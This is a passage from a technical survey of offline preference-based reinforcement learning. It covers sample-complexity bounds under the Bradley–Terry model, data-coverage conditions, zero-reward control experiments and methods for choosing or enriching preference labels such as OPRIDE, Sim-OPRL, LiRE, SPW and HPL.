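For preferences, OPAC replaces the squared error in $F$ with the logistic loss. It calculates the other two terms from the $2n$ trajectories in the $n$ labelled pairs. The guarantee becomes

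$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{1+\frac1\alpha}\;\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c\,H\,C}{n}}\right].$$

This looks like the earlier rate with two constants added, and Ren and Xie describe it as preserving the dependence on $H$ up to constants of the preference model. Those constants themselves depend on $H$, though. The more important one is

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\min_{|w|\le H}\frac{e^{\gamma w}}{(1+e^{\gamma w})^2}.$$

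Here $w$ is the difference between two returns and $\gamma$ is how strongly the judge reacts to it. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, $\gamma=1$ and the fraction is the slope of the logistic curve at $w$. The slope is lowest where the returns differ most, so $1/\alpha$ is twice the reciprocal of the slope at $w=H$. The other constant, $c$, grows only roughly linearly with $H$ and matters much less.

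| Difference in returns | Chance of preferring the better trajectory | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,028 |

The inverse slope is roughly the number of labels needed to measure a difference with a standard error of 1. Four labels are enough when the returns are about equal. At a difference of 10, the judge makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons, so about 22,000 labels are needed.

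The inverse slope is $e^w+2+e^{-w}$, so the bound grows exponentially with the range of returns. When returns can differ by up to 10, $1/\alpha$ is about 44,000, and the bound on labelled pairs grows by the same factor. With $\gamma=1$ and step rewards between 0 and 1, the range is $H$, so the factor is nearly a billion for a 20-step task. If the judge reacts less strongly on longer tasks, with $\gamma=1/H$, the growth is no longer exponential, but $1/\alpha$ is still about $10H^2$ and the bound on pairs grows as $H^6$.

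Jia and colleagues' own bound for preferences has an exponential factor, which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model and not to a weakness of the proof. If $V$ is the largest possible difference in returns, the number of pairs grows as $e^{V}$ in Ren and Xie's bound, $e^{2V}$ in Zhan and colleagues' and $e^{4V}$ in Jia and colleagues'. Measuring one large difference directly takes about $e^V$ labels, so the higher exponents probably come from the proofs.

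Even $e^V$ is a worst case, because $\alpha$ uses the slope at the flattest point of the curve, whether or not the data contain pairs of trajectories with returns that far apart. Suppose each step of a 20-step chain gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and the actions in the data were chosen by coin toss. The returns of two random trajectories then typically differ by about 3, where the inverse slope is 22. At the maximum difference of 20, the inverse slope is 485 million.

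A learner can also measure a large difference in stages. If the data include trajectories with returns of 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, about 500 comparisons between neighbouring returns measure the difference between 0 and 10 as precisely as 22,000 direct comparisons. Exponential growth in the number of comparisons is unavoidable when the data contain no trajectories with returns in between, as when the judge compares a rare, very good outcome only with poor ones.

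### Do the data have to cover whole trajectories?

OPAC's guarantee requires only per-step coverage, whereas Zhan and colleagues had concluded that learning from trajectory preferences requires coverage of whole trajectories, which can be a far stronger condition. If the best policy takes each action twice as often as it appears in the data, per-step coverage is 2, but a given 20-step trajectory may be $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as likely under the best policy as in the data.

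Their algorithm, FREEHAND, is pessimistic about rewards in the way described earlier. From the set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that explain the labels almost as well as the best one, it chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is a reference, usually the recorded behaviour. Copying the reference scores exactly zero under every reward function, so when the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the chosen policy does at least as well as the reference. Finding the maximum is computationally hard in general.

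The reward $r(\tau)$ in this analysis may be any function of the whole trajectory, and the policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. With known transitions, the loss is at most about

$$k\,C_r\sqrt{\frac{\log N_r}{n}},$$

where $k$ is the largest inverse slope, $N_r$ measures the number of candidate rewards and $C_r$ measures coverage. Let $D(\tau,\tau')$ be the error that a candidate makes in the difference between two trajectories' rewards. $C_r$ is the largest value, over the candidates, of the average error between the best policy and the reference, divided by the root-mean-square error on recorded pairs. It is at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$, where $C_{\text{traj}}$ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and in the data. If the transitions are unknown, a second term appears, but it depends only on per-step coverage.

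Two lower bounds support the conclusion. One shows that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than about $\sqrt{(C_{\text{traj}}-1)/n}$ when the dataset is large enough. The other is the earlier result that per-step coverage alone can't guarantee a good policy when the pairs may come from any distribution, such as the one produced by the two operators who always chose L or always chose R.

OPAC escapes that result because its data must come from a single policy that looks only at the current state. On a chain with two actions, we can calculate what this changes. Let $d_t$ be the reward model's error in how much better R is than L at step $t$. The variance of the error in a recorded trajectory's total is

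$$\frac14\sum_{t=1}^{H}d_t^2\quad\text{for coin tosses, and}\quad\frac14\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H}d_t\Big)^2\quad\text{for the two operators.}$$

The first expression is zero only if every $d_t$ is zero, while the second is zero whenever the errors cancel, however large they are. Coin tosses produce every possible combination of the errors, and in most of them the errors don't cancel.

The first expression also limits the error on trajectories that the data rarely contain. Relative to the average recorded trajectory, the error on the best path is a sum of terms $\pm d_t/2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most $\sqrt H$ times the standard deviation of the error in the data. The labels on other paths therefore constrain the best path's estimated return, even if that path is one in a million.

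Jia and colleagues extend this argument to tasks with many states through what they call the change of trajectory measure lemma. For any error function $g$ over steps, and data from a policy $\mu$ that looks only at the current state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]\;\lesssim\;H^3C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $C$ is the per-step coverage of $\pi$. The proof builds on the earlier observation that accurate totals nearly fix the accumulated error at every commonly visited state. Recorded trajectories seldom visit the remaining states, and $\pi$ visits those at most $C$ times as often. Most of its trajectories therefore avoid them, which leaves no room for a large total error. The factor $C$ applies to visits to individual states, so it isn't multiplied by itself at every step.

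Yuan and colleagues tightened the lemma later in 2025, and Ren and Xie use their version. It bounds the square of the average error under $\pi$ by $HC$ times the average squared error in the data. The same inequality improves the guarantee for FREEHAND. If both trajectories in every pair come from one policy of this kind and rewards add up over steps, $C_r^2$ is at most $HC/2$. For 20 coin tosses, the bound is 20 instead of a million. FREEHAND therefore doesn't need whole-trajectory coverage on such data either, so the difference comes from how the data were collected rather than from which of these two algorithms is used.

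This assumption is easy to violate. The PAWS experiments combined data from four policies of different skill, so an early action is evidence of which policy is acting, and therefore of the later actions, even when the state is known. The theorems by Jia and colleagues and by Ren and Xie don't cover such mixtures. A mixture may be more informative than the two operators' data, but neither theorem shows how much worse it is than data from a single policy.

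### When one failed step spoils the trajectory

Some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, fail if any step is wrong. Ren and Xie model these tasks by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and multiplying the rewards instead of adding them, so a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The chain then works like a combination lock. At each step one of the two actions is correct, and the label is 1 only if the whole sequence is correct. The recorded policy again tosses coins, so per-step coverage is still 2, but each trajectory opens the lock with probability $2^{-H}$. Nearly every label is 0, and a 0 rules out only the one sequence that was tried. For any learner, some combination leads to an expected loss of at least

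$$\frac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

If $n$ is at most $2^{H-2}$, the expected loss is at least 1/8, so at $H=20$ a learner needs more than 262,144 trajectories to guarantee a lower expected loss. A learner that saw which steps succeeded would need only one trajectory, because if an action fails, the other one is correct. If the label gave the number of successful steps, 20 suitably chosen trajectories would be enough. The lock is hard because multiplying the step outcomes together removes nearly all the information about single steps.

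Comparisons don't help if the judge bases them on the same outcomes. Anyone with the two labels could generate the preference, so it contains no more information than they do. A learner would still need more than 131,072 pairs.

This is a worst case in which the recorded policy has no skill. If it chose correctly 95% of the time at each of the 20 steps, 36% of its trajectories would open the lock, and a single success would reveal the combination. Per-step coverage is 2 for the unskilled policy and 1.05 for the skilled one. The gap compounds over 20 steps, so the corresponding ratios for the winning trajectory are about a million and 2.8.

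For other ways of combining step rewards, Ren and Xie identify two quantities that determine the difficulty. The first, $\kappa$, compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the trajectory outcomes they produce:

$$\kappa=\sup_{r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_t\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r(s_t,a_t)-r'(s_t,a_t))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

A large $\kappa$ means that very different step rewards can produce almost the same labels. On the lock, $\kappa$ equals $H\,2^{H-1}$, or about ten million at 20 steps. The second quantity, $\chi$, is the same ratio with Bellman targets in the denominator. For sums, $\chi$ is 1. For products, the target at each step is that step's reward times the chance that all later steps succeed, so the target hardly depends on the reward when that chance is small.

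A generalised version of OPAC has a guarantee that is polynomial in $H$ when both quantities are moderate and the outcome can be calculated backwards from the last step, with each stage linear in the result of the next. However, $\kappa$ can be infinite even when the outcome is an ordinary sum. This happens if two candidate rewards differ only by shaping, because their outcomes are identical but their step rewards are not. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so a large $\kappa$ suggests that a task may be hard but doesn't prove it.

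Redefining the state doesn't make the lock easier. If the state includes every action so far, as in the usual description of language models, the outcome becomes a single reward at the last step, and the objective is an ordinary sum again. But the recorded policy reaches the winning final state only once in $2^H$ attempts, so per-step coverage rises from 2 to $2^H$.

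## How few comparisons are enough?

The bounds for long tasks require very large numbers of labels, yet learners in simulated control have done well with only ten. The term "sparse preference data" covers three different shortages, which are useful to separate.

One problem is a shortage of labelled pairs. Ten labels have only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible combinations, so a given training procedure can produce at most 1,024 different policies from them. A 20-step chain with two actions per step has about a million possible policies. Ten labels therefore can't single out the best one unless the reward model generalises between steps. The direct remedy is to collect more labels.

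Each label also gives only one bit of feedback. In Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE experiments, that bit applies to a pair of 50-step segments, or 100 actions. More labels help separate the contributions of those actions only if the newly compared segments contain the same steps in other combinations.

Finally, the labels cover a tiny part of the data. The robot-arm datasets in those experiments have 1,000 trajectories each, so the judge sees at most 20 of them in ten comparisons. The reward model has to estimate the rewards in the remaining trajectories, at least 980 of them, and the choice of pairs matters as much as their number.

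### Datasets that hardly need a reward

A good score after ten labels doesn't prove that ten were enough, because on some datasets a learner does well with none. Shin and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. They replaced every true reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies with advantage-weighted regression. If $G$ is the score with true rewards, and $b_{\max}$ and $b_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores among the two fake rewards and a random policy, they measured

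$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(G-b_{\max},\,0)}{G-b_{\min}}.$$

| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 87% |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
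| Hopper, medium data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert data | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20%, which only five of 17 datasets met: the first four in the table and a kitchen task at 25%. HalfCheetah barely met it, and the kitchen scores for true and zero rewards both round to 0.3.

With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression just imitates the data, so the test mainly measures how much true rewards improve on imitation. A poor policy learner can make a dataset look as if it needs no reward. On HalfCheetah, the learner given true rewards scored only 468 when trained on expert data, compared with 4,096 on medium data, so it was evidently making poor use of the expert data.

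Imitation can't explain everything, though. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards or the true rewards with their signs reversed. Some did better than imitation, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism. An offline algorithm that avoids unfamiliar actions also learns to avoid situations that would force it into them later. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

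$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c}(s_0)\le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the data contain, and $c$ is 1 for any action in any state that the data lack and 0 otherwise. The constraint tells the learner to stay within the data for the whole task. If every policy that does so is a good one, the reward hardly matters.

This often happens by accident. The simulated hopper's recordings end when it falls, so the long recordings are the good ones, and a policy that stays within the data has to stay upright. In one set of hopper data, the score was almost proportional to the length of the recording. On HalfCheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, the wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The wrong rewards also did worse than true rewards on hopper and walker data from many stages of training, which contain several ways of surviving,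 not all of them good.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. Choi and colleagues did this for their robot-arm data, the "replay" datasets later used to test PVO. Across the eight tasks, IQL succeeded in 86% of attempts with true rewards, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with reversed rewards. A high success rate on these data is therefore good evidence that the learner used the preferences.

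On three of the eight tasks, an ordinary reward model trained on 500 comparisons beat the zero-reward control by less than one percentage point, if at all. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, for example, policies trained with either reward succeeded about 25% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons to 1,000 barely changed this.

### What one more label tells the learner

Suppose the learner knows that the returns of two trajectories differ by $w$ but not which is higher. One label from a Bradley–Terry judge raises the odds that the preferred trajectory has the higher return from even to $e^w:1$. The table shows this effect for three values of $w$. The last column is the inverse slope of the logistic curve, as in the discussion of sample complexity.

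| Difference in returns | Chance of preferring the better one | Information about the order, in bits | Labels for 19-to-1 odds on the order | Labels to measure the difference with a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.002 | about 590 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 6 or 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 1 | 150 |

When two trajectories have nearly equal returns, a label is close to a coin toss and gives almost no information about which is better, though repeated labels quickly show that the difference is small. When the returns are far apart, one label settles the order, and the next hundred add little. When the difference is moderate, a reasonable number of labels shows both the order and the size of the difference.

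How much a label tells the learner also depends on what the learner can already predict. If it can predict the answer with 99% confidence, the label carries at most 0.08 bits, however useful it would have been at the start. Good questions are those the judge can answer reliably but whose answers the learner can't predict.

A simulated judge that never makes mistakes changes the first row completely, because it always ranks two returns correctly, even when they are nearly equal. Experiments with such judges can therefore make close comparisons look more useful than they would be with people.

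### Choosing pairs from the recordings

Shin and colleagues ask for preferences on the pairs on which their reward models disagree most. This beat random choice on four of the five datasets that passed their test and lost on the fifth, the traffic task.

However, choosing questions by reward disagreement can waste some of them. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two actions have uncertain rewards but lead to a dead end, while two others have known rewards and lead somewhere valuable. A learner that looks for uncertain rewards asks about the first two, although the best policy takes neither.

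OPRIDE therefore looks for disagreement about values. It trains two reward models on the labels so far and learns a value function, $V_1$ or $V_2$, from each. It then asks the judge about the recorded pair with the largest value of

$$\Big|\big[V_1(\tau)-V_2(\tau)\big]-\big[V_1(\tau')-V_2(\tau')\big]\Big|.$$

The expression is large when the two value functions give very different estimates of how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau'$. After each answer, OPRIDE updates its models and chooses again.

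With ten comparisons per task, it averaged more than 65 points on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30 for the method of Shin and colleagues. In the seven-task test described earlier, choosing pairs by value disagreement instead of at random raised the score from 58 to 83, while choosing them by reward disagreement gave 57. Most of the gain came from peg insertion and sweeping, but value disagreement still beat random choice by 13 points on the other five tasks.

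Adding labels helped up to about 30 and made little difference after that. On the pushing task, the score rose from 51 with 10 labels to 77 with 20 and 83 with 30, but only to 84 with 100. On a disassembly task, it rose from 27 to 36 over the first 30 labels and reached 38 with 100. This fits the two-part bound for OPRIDE, in which more labels shrink one part of the error but not the part that depends on the unlabelled recordings.

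The pushing task also shows how much the conclusion can depend on the control. Ten labels would have added almost nothing over the zero-reward score of 57.5 mentioned earlier, but nearly everything over the 1.2 marked as behaviour cloning in the experiment that varied the number of labels. These two scores are hard to reconcile, because both runs should have amounted to imitation. The coffee-pushing task is clearer, with scores of 8 for zero rewards, 3 for imitation and 59 for OPRIDE.

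Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to compare 50 pairs each for five Atari games. OPRIDE had the highest score in every game. In Breakout it scored 257, while the next-best method scored 154.

### Asking about trajectories that never happened

However well a learner chooses, recorded pairs may not contain the comparison it needs. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by asking the judge about simulated trajectories. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

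1. Train several models of the transitions on the unlabelled recordings.
2. Train several reward models on the labels so far.
3. For each reward model, find a policy that does well in the simulated environment, with a penalty wherever the transition models disagree.
4. Run these policies in the simulation and show the judge the two trajectories whose comparison the reward models find most uncertain.

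The L/R example shows why this can succeed where more labels on recorded pairs cannot. A transition model trained on LL and RR can also simulate RL and LR. Each is the best path under one of the reward estimates that fit the labels, so the method would select them for the judge to compare. Their true returns differ by 4, so the judge prefers RL with probability 0.98, and one such answer makes LR a very unlikely choice. The even split predicts a tie, so ruling it out with odds of 19 to 1 takes about five such answers in a row.

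The theory reflects the same advantage. With $N_p$ labels on simulated pairs, the policy falls short of the best by at most about

$$\varepsilon_T + 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_r/\delta)}{N_p}},$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ is the loss from errors in the transition model, $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve, $N_r$ measures the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For recorded pairs, the second term is multiplied by a coverage constant like the one for FREEHAND, which can be very large.

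Labels reduce only the second term, so the number needed grows as $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss and $\varepsilon_T$ is the transition loss. If the acceptable loss is 20 points, raising the transition loss from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of labels needed.

Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to score at least 80 out of a possible 100. The last column is for a method that could run its policies in the real environment.

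| Task | Recorded pairs, chosen by uncertainty | Simulated pairs | Real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small star-shaped task | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room grid | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The saving in comparisons is very large on the star-shaped task but only 23% to 30% on the next three. The sepsis result is more impressive, although access to the real environment cut the number of comparisons by another two thirds. This suggests that many of them were needed only because of errors in the transition model.

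Simulated pairs also require a judge who is still available after the recordings have been analysed and can assess events that never happened. Pace and colleagues see an advantage to using simulated pairs in medicine, where experts could give opinions without seeing real patients' records.

### Letting the reward model do the labelling

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also simulates extra trajectories, but uses its reward model instead of a judge to label each simulated pair, marking the higher-scoring trajectory as preferred. Since a poor reward model would produce many wrong labels, LEASE trains several and keeps only the pairs on which their predictions are confident and vary little between models. It then retrains on the human and artificial labels together.

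The artificial labels contain no new information about what the judge wants. A reward model that has learned the even split gives RL and LR equal scores, so LEASE would discard the one pair that could correct it. If all the reward models have learned −1 and 3, they confidently label LR as better, and LEASE adds the mistake to its training data. Confident labels also have little effect on the reward estimates for the trajectories they describe. If the model already assigns a label a probability of 0.95, the gradient on each step's estimated reward has a magnitude of only 0.05.

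Artificial labels can still make a network's predictions more consistent across the states that the policy will visit. Liu and colleagues report that, on D4RL, LEASE performs about as well as its baseline with fewer human labels. This result is persuasive only for the D4RL datasets where training with a wrong reward produces a poor policy.

Another way to avoid asking people for preference labels is to reuse labels from other tasks. PrefO2O, by Wang and colleagues, needs no human labels on a new task, but it learns that task online.

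### Sorting segments into lists

LiRE, a method by Choi and colleagues, gets more information from each human answer by reusing the same segments. It places each new segment in a ranked list by binary search. The judge compares the new segment with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. If the judge calls a tie, the two segments share a place. Every segment in the finished list counts as better than all those below it.

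With 500 labels divided among five lists, LiRE produced more than 5,600 training pairs, or about 11 per label. But these pairs contained only about 240 different segments, whereas 500 independent pairs would contain 1,000.

The added pairs follow logically from the answers, but they change what the reward model learns. When all estimates start equal, each win pushes a segment's total up by 0.5 and each loss pushes it down by 0.5. A segment in position $m$ from the bottom of a list of $M$ wins $m-1$ comparisons and loses $M-m$, so the net push is

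$$\frac{(m-1)-(M-m)}{2}=m-\frac{M+1}{2}.$$

In a ranked list of nine, the top segment gets a push of 4, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −4. With independent pairs, the preferred segment gets 0.5 and the other −0.5, so an excellent segment can get the same push as one that was merely better than something terrible. The list therefore gives a rough measure of how good each segment is, which a single comparison doesn't, although the difference in return between adjacent ranks may vary.

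LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with $\hat R(A)/(\hat R(A)+\hat R(B))$, where all rewards are positive. This "linear" formula depends on the ratio of two totals instead of their difference, and it spreads out the estimates for the best segments. The table shows separately how the two changes and longer training affect the average success rate over eight tasks with 500 labels.

| Training pairs | Bradley–Terry, 300 passes | Linear, 300 passes | Bradley–Terry, 5,000 passes |
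|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 54% | 57% |
| From ranked lists | 46% | 75% | 75% |

Much of LiRE's apparent advantage in the usual comparison comes from the formula and from stopping training early. Training the ordinary reward model for longer raised its success rate by 16 points with no new labels. But the lists still added 18 points after long training with the standard formula, so the ranking itself also helps.

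The same confound affects the claim that LiRE with 200 labels beats 1,000 independent pairs. It won on seven of the eight tasks, averaging 66% against 44%, but LiRE used the linear formula and the competing method did not. In a cleaner test with human labels, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. With the standard formula, lists raised the success rate from 38% to 78%.

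Lists require consistent preferences. If the judge prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no ranking matches all three answers. A careless answer early in the search can also send a segment to the wrong half of the list and create many wrong pairs. Choi and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels, and the success rate fell less with LiRE than with independent pairs.

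Mistakes on close comparisons matter less, since the segment usually still ends up near its proper place. But LiRE did better when the simulated judge made finer distinctions, and its advantage nearly vanished on one task when the judge declared many more ties. A human judge would be least reliable on those fine distinctions.

### When more labels stop helping

In earlier experiments, PAWS improved greatly between 50 and 500 labels, while PVO did nearly as well on the dial-turning task with 100 labels as with many more. To find out whether more labels are likely to help, one can train several reward models that all fit the existing labels and learn a policy from each.

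If the policies differ and the reward models predict different answers for some recorded pair, a label on that pair should help. It helps most when the true difference is large enough for the judge to answer reliably. If the models disagree only about pairs of nearly equal trajectories, it may take hundreds of labels to establish which trajectory is better, and the answer may hardly affect the return.

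If the models agree about every recorded pair but still recommend different policies, as with LL and RR, more labels on those pairs won't help. The judge has to see the actions in a new combination. Pace and colleagues found a related problem when they varied the quality of the recordings. Labels were generally more useful when the recordings were closer to optimal, but recordings made entirely by an optimal policy were too similar for the reward model to learn much from them.

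A simulation can produce new combinations of actions only if the recordings show where each action leads. If none of them included L at step two, the learner would need a new recording before it could usefully query the judge about the sequence RL.

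## What added information shows which steps mattered?

When the recorded pairs don't determine a step's reward, a learner might get more information from new comparisons, an expert's demonstration, a record of what followed each step, or a note of when the robot finished each part of a task. In the L/R example, the labels on LL and RR show that R's two rewards add up to 2, but the learner needs more information to tell whether they are 3 and −1 or 1 and 1.

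Added information can show which steps mattered only if it would differ under different step rewards. An expert demonstrates RL if R earns 3 and then −1, but RR if R earns 1 both times, so a demonstration is evidence about how RR's total reward of 2 is split between its steps. A rule that gives most of the credit to the end of every segment produces the same answer in both cases, so it is an assumption, not evidence, and can help only if it suits the task.

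### Resemblance to a demonstration

Gao and colleagues use a demonstration to decide how much each step of a labelled segment should count. Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), finds the demonstrated state and action $(s^*,a^*)$ most similar to each step and measures the distance $D$ between them. It turns the distances into weights and puts a weighted return into the Bradley–Terry formula:

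$$d_t=D\big((s_t,a_t),(s^*,a^*)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/T}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/T}},\qquad \hat R_w=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. When $T$ is 0.7, steps at distances of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. When $T$ is very large, all the weights are nearly equal. A label now raises or lowers each step's reward in proportion to the step's weight.

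Gao and colleagues designed SPW after plotting a standard model's rewards within single segments. On a box-closing task, the model's rewards were almost flat, although the true reward varied a lot. On a peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of steps had a normalised true reward below 0.05, but the standard model rated most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. The distribution of SPW's rewards was much closer to the true one, with a KL divergence of 0.48 instead of 4.46. SPW also followed the true reward closely in the plots of individual segments. These plots are better evidence that the right steps got the high rewards, because shuffling the rewards among the steps would leave the distribution unchanged.

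As explained earlier, the curves are flat because every step gets the same gradient. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the flatness to a loss that stops changing the rewards once the preferred trajectory has the higher total. SPW's own results support the first explanation, because SPW keeps the logistic loss and changes only the weights, yet its curves aren't flat.

The main test used the eight robot-arm tasks that Choi and colleagues had prepared, with one demonstration from a trained policy and IQL as the policy learner. The table gives success rates in percent. The version of D-REX adapted for this test adds artificial labels that rank the demonstration above ordinary recordings.

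| Method | Has the demonstration | Average, 100 labels | Average, 200 labels | Box-closing, 100 labels | Box-closing, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | no | 45 | 42 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Preference Transformer | no | 34 | 39 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LiRE | no | 54 | 56 | 16.8 | 25.6 |
| D-REX | yes | 47 | 45 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| SPW | yes | 62 | 69 | 46.8 | 41.2 |

Other methods beat SPW in some tests. With both label counts, LiRE scored higher at pulling a handle (61 to 53, then 65 to 59), and with 200 labels it scored higher at turning a dial (50 to 48). With 100 labels, Shin and colleagues' method led by less than a point at pulling a lever.

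Some of SPW's lead comes simply from having a demonstration. Imitating that one demonstration closed the box in 17.6% of attempts, far more often than the standard model did. On a sweeping task, a reward based only on similarity to the demonstration succeeded 54% of the time with no labels, compared with 50% for SPW with 100 labels. But the similarity reward almost always failed on three other tasks, so the preferences added something. The weights also helped, since equal weights did clearly worse than the weights produced at any of the four finite temperatures Gao and colleagues tried.

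SPW also outperformed Preference Transformer with 200 human labels. It closed the box in 56% of attempts, compared with 19%, and succeeded at a second sweeping task in 70%, compared with 39%.

However, the weights measure only resemblance to the demonstration, so they can penalise the expert's actions when these appear in rejected segments. Suppose an expert demonstrates RL, while the labels still cover only LL and RR. Let the distance be 0 for an action that matches the demonstration and 1 for one that doesn't. With $T=0.7$, the weights for steps one and two are 0.81 and 0.19 in RR, and 0.19 and 0.81 in LL. Most labels favour RR, so training raises the reward for R at the two steps in the proportions 0.81 and 0.19, and lowers the reward for L in the proportions 0.19 and 0.81. R therefore gains the same lead over L at both steps, and the policy chooses RR. The expert's action at step two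 gets the lowest reward of all, because SPW assigns most of the penalty for a rejected segment to the step that most resembles the demonstration.

In a larger dataset, steps like the expert's also occur in preferred segments, which can outweigh this effect. A learner that ranked the demonstration above RR would get the example right, because the two differ only at step two. D-REX uses the demonstration this way but did worse than SPW on average. Gao and colleagues suspect that its artificial labels conflicted with the real ones.

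### What happened after the step

A judge who sees a gamble succeed may prefer the whole segment, and the standard model may then give credit to the decision to gamble. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HPL, a method that separates the decision from its outcome by letting the reward for a step depend on what followed it. HPL scores a segment as $\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t,z_t)$, where $z_t$ summarises the next $k$ steps, and fits this score to the labels with the usual logistic loss.

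The policy learner needs a reward that doesn't depend on a future it can't see, so HPL averages over the possible futures:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(z\mid s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a,z)\big].$$

The distribution $f$ describes how likely each future is after the step. HPL learns it from the unlabelled recordings with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the steps that follow into a short list of numbers and learns how likely each list is.

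In an example with four comparisons, a risky action wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses, while a safe action leads to a neutral result. However, three of the five risky attempts in the labelled pairs are wins. The first update to a standard model, which adjusts each step separately, raises the risky action's reward by 0.5 and lowers the safe action's by 0.5. In almost half of 500 runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard model gave the risky action the higher reward, even though it predicted every label correctly. HPL consistently gave the safe action the higher reward, because the unlabelled recordings showed how rarely the risky action won.

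As in the earlier gamble, value learning can correct the same mistake if the reward model credits the winning and losing states. Gao and colleagues accept that the standard model could still lead to the best policy in their example. With HPL, reaching that policy depends less on where the reward model puts the credit.

The recordings show how often each outcome follows an action, but not which step produced the reward. If they contain only LL and RR, the same future always follows R at step one, so averaging over futures can't separate the two steps, and the total can still be split between them in any way. The average also depends on who made the recordings. In the earlier doorway example, the reward assigned to choosing the doorway could include the effect of the novices' crashes, even if the new policy would steer better.

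On four locomotion datasets with human labels, HPL averaged 90, compared with 78 for the standard model and 81 for Preference Transformer. It also did better on most tasks where the labelled and unlabelled recordings came from policies of different quality, which is where averaging over the unlabelled futures should help. Looking further ahead generally improved the results up to a point, but looking beyond that made them less stable, probably because the network couldn't summarise long futures accurately.

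HPL's largest gain was on a pen-turning task with human demonstrations, where it scored 71 and the standard model scored 14. That baseline looks weak, since imitating the preferred segments scored 36. In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got 57 on the human demonstrations for this task using a standard reward model followed by IQL, though with different labels.

### Attention as a measure of importance

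Transformers calculate attention weights, which control how much each part of a sequence contributes to the result at another part. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used such weights to model a judge who pays more attention to some moments than to others. Their network predicts

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t w^A_t\,\hat r^A_t-\sum_t w^B_t\,\hat r^B_t\Big),$$

where $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to step $t$, and $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The weights in a segment add up to 1.

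Letting the reward depend on earlier steps helps when the current state lacks information the reward needs. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, and training with an ordinary reward model failed. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned over, which its current position and speed don't show.

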